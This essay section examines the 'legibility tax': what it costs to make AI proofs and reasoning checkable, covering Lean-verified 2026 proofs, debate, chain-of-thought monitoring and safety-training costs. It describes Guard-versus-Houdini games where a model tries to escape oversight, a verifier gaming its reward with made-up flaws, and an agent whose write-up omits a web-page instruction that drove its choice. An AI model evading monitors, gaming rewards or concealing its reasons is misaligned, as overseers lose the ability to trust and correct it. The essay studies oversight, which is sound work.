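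The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was much larger. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17.4 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. The organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics confirmed the proof the next day. Running their checker took longer than it would for a short proof, but required no more knowledge of number theory.

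Using a formal checker does take extra work, since someone has to write the formal version. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* quotes The Economist's count that only 127 of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with such code. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a critical blog post, quotes OpenAI's announcement of a proof about the existence of Yang–Mills theories, which physicists use to describe forces between particles. According to the announcement, the model produced the written proof on 9 September, and OpenAI held back the release until the Lean version was finished on 16 October. This 37-day delay resembles Leike's time-to-deployment tax, but it doesn't show how much compute the translation took.

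Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had a Lean proof. About 595 papers lacked one, so their withdrawal rate was around 0.5 percent. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one withdrawal among the 127 papers with Lean code, so finding none is weak evidence that the extra work of formal checking prevented errors.

Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. The people who confirmed the Riemann proof first checked that it proved the right theorem. This was easier because Lean's library already contained an expert-reviewed definition of the hypothesis. In the Yang–Mills case, *Secret Unified Physics Slop* criticizes the press release for never explaining exactly what "existence" means.

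A theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so a formal checker such as Lean saves the human reader almost all of the work. It saves less work for software, because a full description of what a program should do can be long and contain its own mistakes. Nobody knows how to write such a description for a business plan or a research proposal, so Lean can't help check those.

AI assistants can be useful in those cases, and they improve along with the models they help to check. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, used one to read the proof. In messages her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she describes asking OpenAI's Astra model what one part of the construction achieved. Astra answered by combining claims from all over the paper.

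Unlike Lean's kernel, an assistant can make the same mistakes as the prover, which may be why the equal-sized verifier in the OpenAI experiment never became harder to fool. An assistant can also reject work that it can't follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, called at least one of the high-profile October results a serious hallucination. A reader who can't follow the mathematics can't easily decide which model to believe.

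### How oversight holds up as the gap widens

If verifiers do fall behind, it matters how quickly their judgement gets worse. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between two AI models. The Guard, usually the less capable of the two, tries to keep the other model under control, and the Houdini tries to escape its oversight. The researchers played every model in each role against the others and gave it two scores, $E_G$ for its skill as a Guard and $E_H$ for its skill as a Houdini. The scores use the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players determines the chance of winning:

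$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard 400 points behind its opponent therefore wins about 9 percent of the time.

Engels and colleagues then plotted these scores against each model's general Elo, a measure of broad competence. The curve they fitted is flat for models too weak to play the game properly, rises in a straight line as models become more capable, and is flat again once they have mastered the game.

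The four oversight games were debate, a wargame, the party game Mafia, and a contest over hidden backdoors in code. The team used the fitted curves to calculate how well a chain of overseers would work, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of the next. When the final model was 400 general Elo points above the first overseer, the calculated success rate was 51.7 percent in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent for backdoors and 9.4 percent in the wargame. Larger gaps lowered these rates.

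Longer chains of oversight don't solve the problem, because every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and both skills rise one for one with general Elo. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in a single step then succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With three equal steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 56 percent.

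These numbers measure oversight success, not a legibility tax. Engels and colleagues didn't compare the stronger model's performance on useful work with and without having to satisfy the Guard. A developer could turn success rates into a tax by refusing to use any model that the Guard beats less than, say, 90 percent of the time, and then measuring how much performance is lost by following this rule. The study supports the idea that a wider capability gap makes oversight worse when the method of oversight stays the same. But the flat part at the top of the curve suggests that this effect has limits, since a Houdini that has already mastered a game gains little from becoming more capable in general.

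### Checking a prover without following it

According to Premise 3, some solutions have no version a limited verifier can check. Research on interactive proofs shows that fewer solutions are like this than one might expect, because a verifier that can query the prover can check an answer without following how the prover reached it.

A standard example, which Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson devised in the 1980s, concerns two networks of dots and connecting lines. The prover claims that they are really different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots would turn one into the other. The verifier can test this without comparing the networks itself:

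1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks and shuffles its labels.
2. It shows the shuffled network to the prover and asks which of the two it came from.
3. It repeats this 20 times and accepts the claim only if every answer is right.

If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one the verifier picked. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover has to guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. By around 1990, computer scientists had proved that a verifier with modest computing power can use more elaborate questions to check any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take astronomically long.

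In the network example, the prover has to compare two networks again to answer each question, so convincing the verifier takes about 20 times as much work as finding the answer. That is a very large compute tax by Leike's measure, but the ratio is the same for small networks and huge ones, so the tax doesn't grow with the task.

An AI developer could rely on such a proof only if the claim is precise and the verifier does its part without mistakes and keeps its random choices secret. The prover must also have enough computing power to answer the verifier's questions, and in some protocols answering them is much harder than solving the original problem. Later work, beginning with Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum in 2008, designed proofs that keep the prover's work manageable for certain kinds of computation.

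*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) adapted the idea to less formal questions. Two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each has an incentive to point out the other's errors. The judge follows only the disputed part of the argument. For example, an argument might split into 10 claims, each of which splits into 10 more, through four levels, ending in 10,000 small steps. If each step takes a minute to check, a person would need about 167 hours to check them all. In a debate, one side picks the claim it thinks is wrong at each level, so the judge sees 40 claims and has to check only one of the final steps.

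Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with modest computing power decide in principle the same very large class of problems as interactive proofs do. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that was given only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The debaters had access to the whole image, so they could locate the useful pixels. That kind of advantage is easy to pass on to a judge, and the experiment doesn't show that people could judge a debate about advanced mathematics.

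### When neither side can find the error

Debate works only if the honest side can find the mistake. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater can prevent this by splitting its case into many claims so that one is false but neither side can tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses an example from Barnes (2020) of testing whether a number is prime.

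Suppose the dishonest side claims that a very large number is prime because it has no factor in any of 1,000 ranges, which together cover every possibility up to the number's square root. The number is actually the product of two large primes, so exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false. Fast tests can show the honest side that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. But to win the debate, the honest side has to name the range that contains a factor, and no known method finds the factors of such large numbers quickly. A random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. An honest model can therefore lose to an argument it knows is wrong, even when it has the judge's full attention.

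Prover-estimator debate changes the honest side's task. The prover still splits its case into smaller claims, but the other model, the estimator, only gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then has to challenge an estimate as too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give every range a 99.9 percent chance of containing no factor. The prover can't exploit this, because it can't identify the exception either. Since the estimates allow for about one false claim among the 1,000, they don't support the conclusion that the number is prime. The estimator can make these estimates with about as much computing power as the prover.

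The guarantee requires what the paper calls stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates for individual steps must not change the verdict on the whole argument. Many correct arguments are not stable. If a proof has 1,000 steps that are all necessary, and the estimator gives each an independent 99.9 percent chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 37 percent chance of being right. More precise estimates would help but would take more computation. Otherwise, an honest prover has to find a different argument that is stable, perhaps one that supports its conclusion in several independent ways.

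Even if debate worked well, a legibility tax would probably remain, because a model that knows the answer and has a correct argument for it might still have to search for a sturdier one, which could be much longer or might not exist. Long mathematical proofs look like a poor fit for prover-estimator debate, but they are the kind of argument that a formal checker handles best. Advice that rests on many separate pieces of evidence seems a better fit for debate. The hardest cases would be long chains of informal reasoning in which every step matters, such as an argument that complicated software is safe.

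The mathematics of 2026 is another reason to be careful before concluding that a solution can't be shortened. Alpöge wrote that his Riemann proof would fill more than 250,000 pages but later called that figure a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he expected most of it to be unnecessary. Others soon cut the proof's code from 17.4 million lines to 300,000 and then to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. Shorter code isn't always clearer, since programmers can save lines with tricks that make it harder to read.

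A better example is the 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in OpenAI's October release. A few weeks later, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had summarised the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante. A half-page summary for specialists omits much that other readers would need. Still, someone judging from the original paper would probably have wrongly concluded that a specialist couldn't understand the argument in an afternoon.

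### Certainty without understanding

According to premise 4, a model with a solution the verifier can't follow has to give up the answer or spend extra effort explaining it. OpenAI and Alpöge instead released the answers with machine-checked proofs and left most of the explaining for later.

For some purposes a Lean certificate is enough. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts writes that she hadn't looked at the Hirsch proof but believed it because of the certificate. The simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, traditionally moves along the edges of a shape from corner to corner. The disproof means no version restricted to such moves can be guaranteed to finish in polynomial time. Huiberts and her colleagues had earlier shown that slightly altering the limits in a problem does give this guarantee, so she could conclude that the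 alteration provably speeds the method up. Requiring a readable proof would have delayed this conclusion without making it more certain.

The proofs were less useful to mathematicians who wanted to know why the theorems are true. Aaronson wrote the day after the October release that almost nobody seemed to have understood any of them. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. It used earlier results without explaining why they applied, its citations were often irrelevant, and its central construction was completely new to her. Weeks later, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that nobody yet knew why the Riemann hypothesis was true (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

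Moshkovitz's complaints have two causes. Irrelevant citations and missing explanations are bad writing, which a model could presumably fix with more effort. A strange new construction takes time to learn however well it is explained. Only the difficulty of learning new ideas has to get worse as models find ideas further from what people already know. The Hirsch paper isn't especially long, at 57 pages (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*), so page counts are a poor guide to how hard such work is to follow.

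None of these cases measures the legibility tax, because nobody had the same model solve the same problems while requiring it to write readably. According to Zvi, OpenAI's model used an average of about three hours of compute for each solution it found, mostly from a single prompt. Alpöge said he couldn't have produced anything readable anyway, so he didn't try to keep the proof short. The results show how hard a proof can be to read when its producers put correctness first. The extra compute needed for a good explanation could be small compared with the compute used to find the proof, or much larger.

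How much this matters depends on what a proof is for. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, so the Riemann code isn't one. On that view, a Lean certificate doesn't reduce the legibility tax, because the machine doesn't check whether people can understand the proof. This requirement seems too strict for someone like Huiberts, who needed only to know whether the conjecture was false. But it is reasonable for someone supervising an AI system, who may need to know why a plan works to notice when it will stop working.

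The work of understanding a result is also easier to share in mathematics than in software. Terence Tao has urged mathematicians to put more effort into digesting proofs, until each theorem has "its right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett quotes him. Kalai reports that the optimisation researcher Jesus De Loera is planning an online seminar on the November results. Once a few specialists have understood a theorem and explained it well in writing, everyone else can learn from them. A company that uses a model for 54-hour software tasks gets much less of this benefit, because understanding one change to a program helps only a little with the next. Even if a hard theorem takes far more effort to explain than a software change, the software company may spend more effort in total.

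## Whether the tax shrinks as models learn to explain themselves

The mathematical proofs of 2026 were hard to read partly because their producers put correctness first. A more capable model might be able to solve the same problems and then explain its solutions clearly. If so, the legibility tax would fall as models improve, as some alignment taxes did in earlier models. The argument has three premises:

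1. Explaining is a skill that improves with capability.
2. A model can solve a problem first and explain the solution afterward.
3. The explanation then takes some extra compute but costs no accuracy.

Solutions and chains of thought need separate tests, because a model works out a solution in its chain of thought and can write it up afterward.

### Detecting a flaw and describing it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested something close to premise 1 in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, before reasoning models existed. They trained five OpenAI models of varying capability on human examples of three tasks: summarising one aspect of a short text, judging whether a summary had flaws, and describing a flaw.

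To compare detecting flaws with describing them, the experiment had each model write two summaries and keep one. In one version, the model kept the summary it rated less likely to be flawed. In the other, the model wrote a criticism of each summary, people judged how serious each criticism was, and the summary with the less serious criticism was kept. If the ratings pick better summaries than the criticisms do, the model can detect problems it doesn't put into words.

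The ratings picked better summaries than the written criticisms did, and the gap was about the same for weak and strong models. Among four artificial tasks, the ratings were better on logic puzzles, but the written criticisms were better on addition and reading comprehension. On most of these tasks, the gap may have shrunk as models got larger, though not on reading comprehension.

In absolute terms, the larger models did explain better. They wrote helpful criticisms of their own summaries more often, even though those summaries were harder to fault. People who saw the best model's criticisms found deliberately planted flaws 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent without help. But on summaries, the models' ability to explain flaws still lagged behind their ability to detect them.

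Part of that gap may come from guessing rather than from a failure to explain. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model could recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that the summary is probably flawed without knowing of any particular flaw. Their models learned only by imitating people, so the result may not carry over to models trained by reinforcement learning.

A more recent result suggests that direct training can improve explanations without improving error detection. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to check mathematical proofs. The verifier lists any problems it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal error. At first the reward depended only on the score and the format, so the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right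 score and citing a made-up flaw.

To prevent this, the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. They included its judgement in the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores stayed equally accurate. Because the meta-verifier also supplied the reward, some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to satisfy that grader.

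Premise 1 is also hard to test on finished proofs because a plot of explanation quality against capability will have the least data for the weakest models. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compares the quality of proofs from 13 frontier models, counting only correct proofs to separate quality from accuracy. Two weaker models produced too few correct proofs to rank alongside the others.

### Rewarding the written proof

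Models can separate solving from explaining, at least on easy problems. Kim and Lee's translator preserved almost all of the solver's accuracy, although nobody tested its explanations on people. Some reasoning models separate the two without a translator. In Jose's tests, their final answers were legible even when the reasoning before them wasn't.

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a test on much harder problems. After training the verifier, Shao and colleagues used it to train a model that writes proofs. The model presents a proof followed by its own assessment of that proof, and its reward is

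$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}\big)$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ is higher when the model's own score is close to the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of the self-assessment. With the right format, the possible rewards include these:

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Accurate and well justified | 1.00 |
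| Omits details | Accurate and well justified | 0.62 |
| Omits details | Calls the proof complete | At most 0.50 |
| Fatal error | Accurate and well justified | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | Calls the proof complete | 0 |

The reward therefore favours both clear proofs and honest self-assessments. A model that solves the problem but skips steps loses at least 0.38. The reward applies to what the model presents, so the model's earlier reasoning can take any form.

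Mathematicians graded the model's proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. This shows that a model can solve very difficult problems while writing proofs that experts can check.

Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparison model for correctness alone, so their results don't show that the legibility tax was zero. It isn't obvious how they could have trained one on proof problems, because many have no final answer to compare with a known one, and a proof that the grader can't follow earns no credit. A partial test would be to measure the model's accuracy on a competition with numerical answers, such as AIME, before and after proof training, but they report results only on proofs.

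The verifier also wasn't weaker than the prover. Each round of proof training started from the verifier's weights, and in the final tests a single model wrote the proofs and checked them. In the OpenAI experiment, a verifier as large as the prover led to high accuracy but poor legibility. The mathematicians' grades are some reassurance that this didn't happen here, but mathematicians are much stronger readers than people given 45 seconds and no scratch paper.

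### The cost of convincing every check

DeepSeekMath-V2 uses far more compute on the hardest problems. It starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks. It then rewrites the best proofs in response to criticism until one passes all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds.

Requiring a proof to pass every check strongly favors clear proofs. Suppose the verifier accepts a particular correct proof 95 percent of the time and its checks are independent. The proof would pass 8 checks 66 percent of the time, 16 checks 44 percent of the time and 64 checks only 4 percent of the time. It would need a 99.8 percent chance of passing each check to have a 90 percent chance of passing all 64. If the verifier sometimes rejects a correct proof because it is unclear, the model has to use compute to rewrite it. That extra compute is a legibility tax, but nobody has measured it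 separately, because the same rounds of rewriting also repair proofs that are wrong.

Later systems use similar rules. The verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if all 8 checks agree. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) required 16 to agree. Its system used three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, and wrote all of its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. It scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The full run generated about 2.31 billion tokens, although all six submitted proofs were available after 707 million.

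More checking doesn't help if every check misses the same error. The Nemotron system earned full marks on four problems and one point each on the other two. Its own verifier and a separate jury of models both estimated a total of about 32, so they gave the two weak proofs about four points between them instead of two. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the model verifiers share.

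*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) found a larger error in the automatic grading of DeepSeekMath-V2 on a set of advanced olympiad problems. The average automatic grade was 73.8, 11.9 points above the human rating. A stricter scoring rule lowered it to 57.7, 4.2 points below the human rating. If model verifiers give proofs scores that are too high, a system can appear to produce checkable proofs with no legibility tax when some of those proofs are wrong.

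Moshkov and colleagues also dropped the self-assessment from the reward when they trained their proof writer, but they don't report what difference this made. Comparing results with and without that part of the reward would have helped show whether learning to assess its own work makes a model better or worse at solving problems.

### Comparisons with correctness-only training

An experiment on logic puzzles does include the missing comparison. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write proofs that state the premises, conclusion and rule of logic for every step. A program then tests whether each step's premises could be true while its conclusion is false. If that is impossible, the step is valid, and later steps can rely on it.

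Each step scores between 0 and 1 depending on how many checks it passes. If the final answer is correct, the steps it depends on get further credit. The model may write a free-form analysis before the proof, but the program checks only the proof.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this method beat every alternative, including training on answers alone, by at least 3.2 percentage points in accuracy and at least 10.8 points in the share of steps that passed the strictest check. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy was already near its ceiling and stayed there, while the share of fully valid steps rose to 94.4 percent, at least 5.1 points above the alternatives. The legibility tax was therefore zero or negative for this verifier.

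This is probably partly because the checker provided more information. Answer-only training indicates that an attempt failed, while the step checks show where. A fairer comparison would give both models the same information about their mistakes and require only one to write a checkable proof.

Zhang and colleagues also found signs of a conflict between the two goals. They measured the angle between the direction of weight change that increases the reward for passing step checks and the direction that increases the reward for correct answers. If the angle is above 90 degrees, a small change that helps one goal tends to hurt the other. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the angle was 96.6 degrees in the early layers and 126.6 degrees in the last layer. Accuracy rose anyway, so such conflict during training doesn't have to produce a tax in the finished model.

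These results are limited evidence about harder work. The puzzles supply their premises in formal logic as well as English, so the program never has to interpret a sentence. Even after training, only 19.4 percent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's steps on the hardest puzzles passed the strictest check. The experiment shows that training can raise legibility from a low level without a tax, but not whether it can reach a high level without one.

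### How two readers judge the same reasoning

The evidence on premise 1 seems contradictory for chains of thought. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reasoning of all five strong models that Emmons and colleagues tested, including GPT-OSS-120B, between 97.3 and 99.9 percent for legibility and between 95.3 and 99.4 percent for coverage, or completeness. But Roytburg and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of their 12 models, was one of the least useful to weaker models.

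The test used 84,396 chains of thought on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions, each cut off at many different points. The small models had up to 1,024 tokens to finish the problem from each cut. A reasoning model's main score is the small models' average success rate across all the cuts.

Finding the last digit of 7 to the power of 2026 shows how both results could be right. A model might write "cycle 7, 9, 3, 1; 2026 mod 4 = 2; so 9", which Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily follow. A small model that receives only "cycle 7, 9, 3, 1" has to work out that the last digits repeat every four powers and that it needs the remainder when 2026 is divided by 4. A longer chain of thought that explained the plan first would help the small model much more, although a strong reader might find it tedious.

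Emmons and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the reader, writing that the grading model's abilities implicitly determine which steps a chain of thought may skip and still get a perfect coverage score. In a small example from their data, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader lowered Qwen3-235B's legibility score from 97.3 to 93.6 percent and DeepSeek-R1's from 99.2 to 97.8 percent, while the two Gemini models' scores barely changed.

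The choice of verifier probably isn't the whole explanation. Roytburg and colleagues got similar rankings with small models of 1, 3.8 and 7 billion parameters, and with some stronger models on a subset of problems. The two studies also differ in other ways:

- Emmons and colleagues grade complete chains of thought, while Roytburg and colleagues use partial ones. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that the value of a partial chain depends on the task, the receiving model's ability, and whether that model may continue reasoning or must answer at once.
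- Emmons and colleagues chose difficult questions. Roytburg and colleagues kept only questions that all 12 models had answered correctly, which were probably easy for GPT-OSS-120B. A strong model can leave out more steps on an easy question.
- A ranking always puts some model last, even if the differences are small.

The two studies partly agree on the two models they both tested. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than GPT-OSS-120B on coverage (98.1 percent versus 96.7 percent) and ranked higher on usefulness (third versus eleventh). But GPT-OSS-120B scored higher on legibility. Its sentences may be easy to read but leave out steps that a weaker model needs.

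### Whether stronger models are less useful to weak readers

The negative correlation that Roytburg and colleagues found between accuracy and usefulness (−0.39) is less clear in their overall rankings. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in usefulness, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth in accuracy and third in usefulness. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.17 across all 12 models and +0.27 without the two GPT-OSS models. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

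The low usefulness of the GPT-OSS models may come from training that favoured short reasoning. Reasoning length correlated with usefulness at 0.68. Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens on average and ranked seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 and ranked second. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the trade-off might exist because developers don't optimise for legibility, rather than because of capability itself. That seems plausible and fits the weak link between capability and monitorability that Xiong and colleagues found. But the correlation with length also suggests that reasoning a weak reader can use will often take more tokens.

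Usefulness to a weak model also partly predicts whether a weak monitor can spot mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues had small models act as monitors and judge whether chains of thought were correct. In one test, a larger model inserted a wrong answer partway through each chain and carried it through to the end. The other test used wrong answers that the 12 models themselves gave to problems most of them missed. Monitors were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors a monitor catches with the share of its warnings that are right.

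On mathematics, the monitors' F1 with inserted errors was 0.93 for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.83 for GPT-OSS-120B. With natural errors, it fell to 0.80 and 0.47. GPT-OSS-120B's low score on natural errors could come from missing steps or from subtler mistakes, since it fails on fewer problems and stronger solvers' errors tend to be harder to catch. On the science questions, usefulness predicted nothing once the researchers controlled for length, presumably because the monitors didn't know enough science.

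Neither study really tests whether capable models are better at explaining. Emmons and colleagues state in their grading instructions that they never asked the models for an explanation, because they wanted to see how readable the reasoning was by default. A model that writes terse reasoning by default could still be excellent at explaining when asked.

### What a write-up leaves out

Premise 2 doesn't hold for chains of thought, because a good write-up doesn't have to reveal how the model reached its answer. An AI agent might choose a software library because of an instruction on a web page, then write an accurate summary of the library's merits that never mentions the page. Separating solving from explaining may therefore remove the legibility tax on solutions without changing the tax on chains of thought.

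A developer could also try to translate the chain of thought, but the translation would be hard to check. Kim and Lee's translator had to keep the solver's final answer, which a program can confirm by comparing two numbers. There is no equally simple test of whether a readable version of the reasoning left out the web page. Someone has to compare it with the original, and anyone who can do that easily doesn't need the translation. If the original is hard but not impossible to read, a specialist could decode a sample, which might be enough to catch a translator that often leaves things out.

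Separating the reasoning from the write-up could even make chains of thought less legible. In the OpenAI experiment, the verifier read the model's working as part of the text, so training kept the working readable. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward covers only the proof and the self-assessment. Developers also have less reason to keep the reasoning readable once a clear write-up satisfies users.

The remaining option is to train the chain of thought to be legible in the first place. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They cut each chain of thought at a random point 30 to 90 percent of the way through and rewarded the model if the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct could continue from there to the correct answer. They weighted this reward ten times as heavily as the reward for the model's own answer.

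The comparison model had the same starting point and training problems, but its reward depended only on its own answer and the format.

| Benchmark | Correctness-only training | With the reward for usable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.2 percent | 77.0 percent |
| Grade-school problems | 89.4 percent | 92.0 percent |
| AMC 2023 | 52.8 percent | 53.5 percent |
| AIME 2024 | 11.6 percent | 14.8 percent |

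The legibility tax was negative on all four benchmarks. The gain on AIME was about one problem out of 30, so it could be chance, but a large tax on the other benchmarks would have been easy to detect. The model also matched the comparison model's accuracy on MATH-500 in about 2.5 times fewer training steps, although each step required extra work from the smaller model.

Sivakumaran and colleagues used a similar method but found a tax of 2.6 points on logic puzzles. Their result may have the opposite sign because they rewarded the model when other models reached the same answer as it did, right or wrong. Lee and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, so their legibility reward also gave the model extra training in correctness. A better control would use the additional compute for more attempts scored only for correctness.

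Lee and colleagues' results are encouraging for premise 3, but their model wrote in a fairly ordinary way to begin with and gets few AIME problems right. The results don't show how the same reward would affect a frontier model trained for far longer with reinforcement learning. The verifier was also a small model from the same family, so a person might not find the reasoning any easier to follow.

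### Whether legible reasoning pays for itself

Even if some tax on chains of thought remains, developers might willingly accept it because readable reasoning makes a model more useful. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, one programmer was struggling with OpenAI's o3-mini, which kept failing at an apparently easy part of a task. OpenAI didn't show users the model's reasoning, so the programmer couldn't see why. Claude's reasoning was visible, and the programmer soon saw that this part of the task needed more written working than o3-mini was giving it. The programmer switched to Claude, despite having no reason to think it was more intelligent.

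Some simple arithmetic shows when this benefit is large enough. Suppose a model solves 75 percent of a user's tasks with illegible reasoning and 70 percent with legible reasoning. If reading the reasoning lets the user fix one in five of the failures, the success rate rises from 70 to 76 percent, and the legible model is the better product. In general, a tax of $T$ pays for itself when users can fix a share of the failures greater than

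$$f = \frac{T}{1 - A_{\text{legible}}}$$

where $A_{\text{legible}}$ is the accuracy of the legible model. This assumes that users can't fix any failures without seeing the reasoning. Here $f$ is 5/30, or about 17 percent. For a stronger pair of models at 97 and 95 percent, the tax is only 2 points, but users would have to fix 40 percent of the failures to make up for it. Those failures would probably also be harder to diagnose.

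The usual reply to the argument is that the benefit ends once users have nothing to add. A programmer can help a model that has misread an instruction or run out of room. But if the model is far better than the programmer at choosing an approach, the programmer won't improve the result by reading its reasoning. The only benefit left to justify the tax would then be safety, which many customers might not pay for.

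Supporters of the argument answer that models could keep reasoning legibly out of habit after it stops benefiting them. If the best models reason legibly for as long as they need their users' advice, the first model that no longer needs it will probably reason legibly too, because nobody will know in advance that this point has come. Monitors would then have at least one chance to read the reasoning of a strongly superhuman model. This seems reasonable if the tax is small. But if illegible reasoning turned out to be much cheaper or more accurate, competing developers would have a good reason to switch to it.

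The benefit to users also depends on whether they can see the reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because the companies provide only summaries of those models' reasoning. A summary may be enough to reveal a misread instruction, but another model can write one even when no user could follow the original reasoning. Most of the remaining commercial benefit then goes to the developer's own staff, who use the original text to find out why a model fails.

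## How earlier trends measured on smaller models held up

All the arguments about more capable models rely on results from models that are small or old by late-2026 standards. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers measured how two related things changed with model size: the performance lost by making a model helpful and harmless, and how much a model relies on its written reasoning. We can now compare those trends with results from later models to see how well they held up.

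### The cost of making models helpful and harmless

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. It began each task with a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two sets of Python programming problems, the prompt made smaller models worse but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it caused a small drop in performance that didn't clearly depend on model size.

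Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried a stronger intervention on models of up to 52 billion parameters. People chose the better of two responses, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward in training. When questions came without worked examples, this training lowered small models' average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks and raised that of the two largest. With worked examples, the two largest scored about the same as before training.

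In a footnote, Bai and colleagues warn against extrapolating from the small models alone, which would have led someone to predict a serious loss at 52 billion parameters. Someone with results from every model size tested would have predicted little or no loss in later, larger models.

That second prediction had weaknesses from the start. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited those models best. The comparison was also with pretrained models that had received no further training. On programming problems, giving such a model a good prompt worked slightly better than the feedback training, so some of the apparent bonus could become a tax when measured against a stronger baseline.

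Safety training again reduced performance in reasoning models. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. Its average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 63.4 to 56.3 percent when the examples included long reasoning. It fell to 32.5 percent when the examples contained only a short, fixed thought and a refusal, below the 40.8 percent the model scored before reasoning training.

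All the models in that study had 32 billion parameters, so it can't show a size trend. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested several sizes in *STAR-1*, training five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on the same 1,000 safety examples. Average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks fell by 1.1 to 3.0 points in the four smaller models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and rose by 1.3 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. This resembles the older pattern, but the evidence is thin because one of the benchmarks, AIME, had only 30 problems, and two extra correct answers there would account for the whole rise.

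Both teams tested the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In the study by Huang and colleagues, its accuracy on GPQA fell by 1.0 point with the long-reasoning examples and by 15.2 points with the short refusals, so changing the examples changed the drop by about 14 points at a single model size. Wang and colleagues kept the examples the same across all five sizes, and their results differed by only about 4 points.

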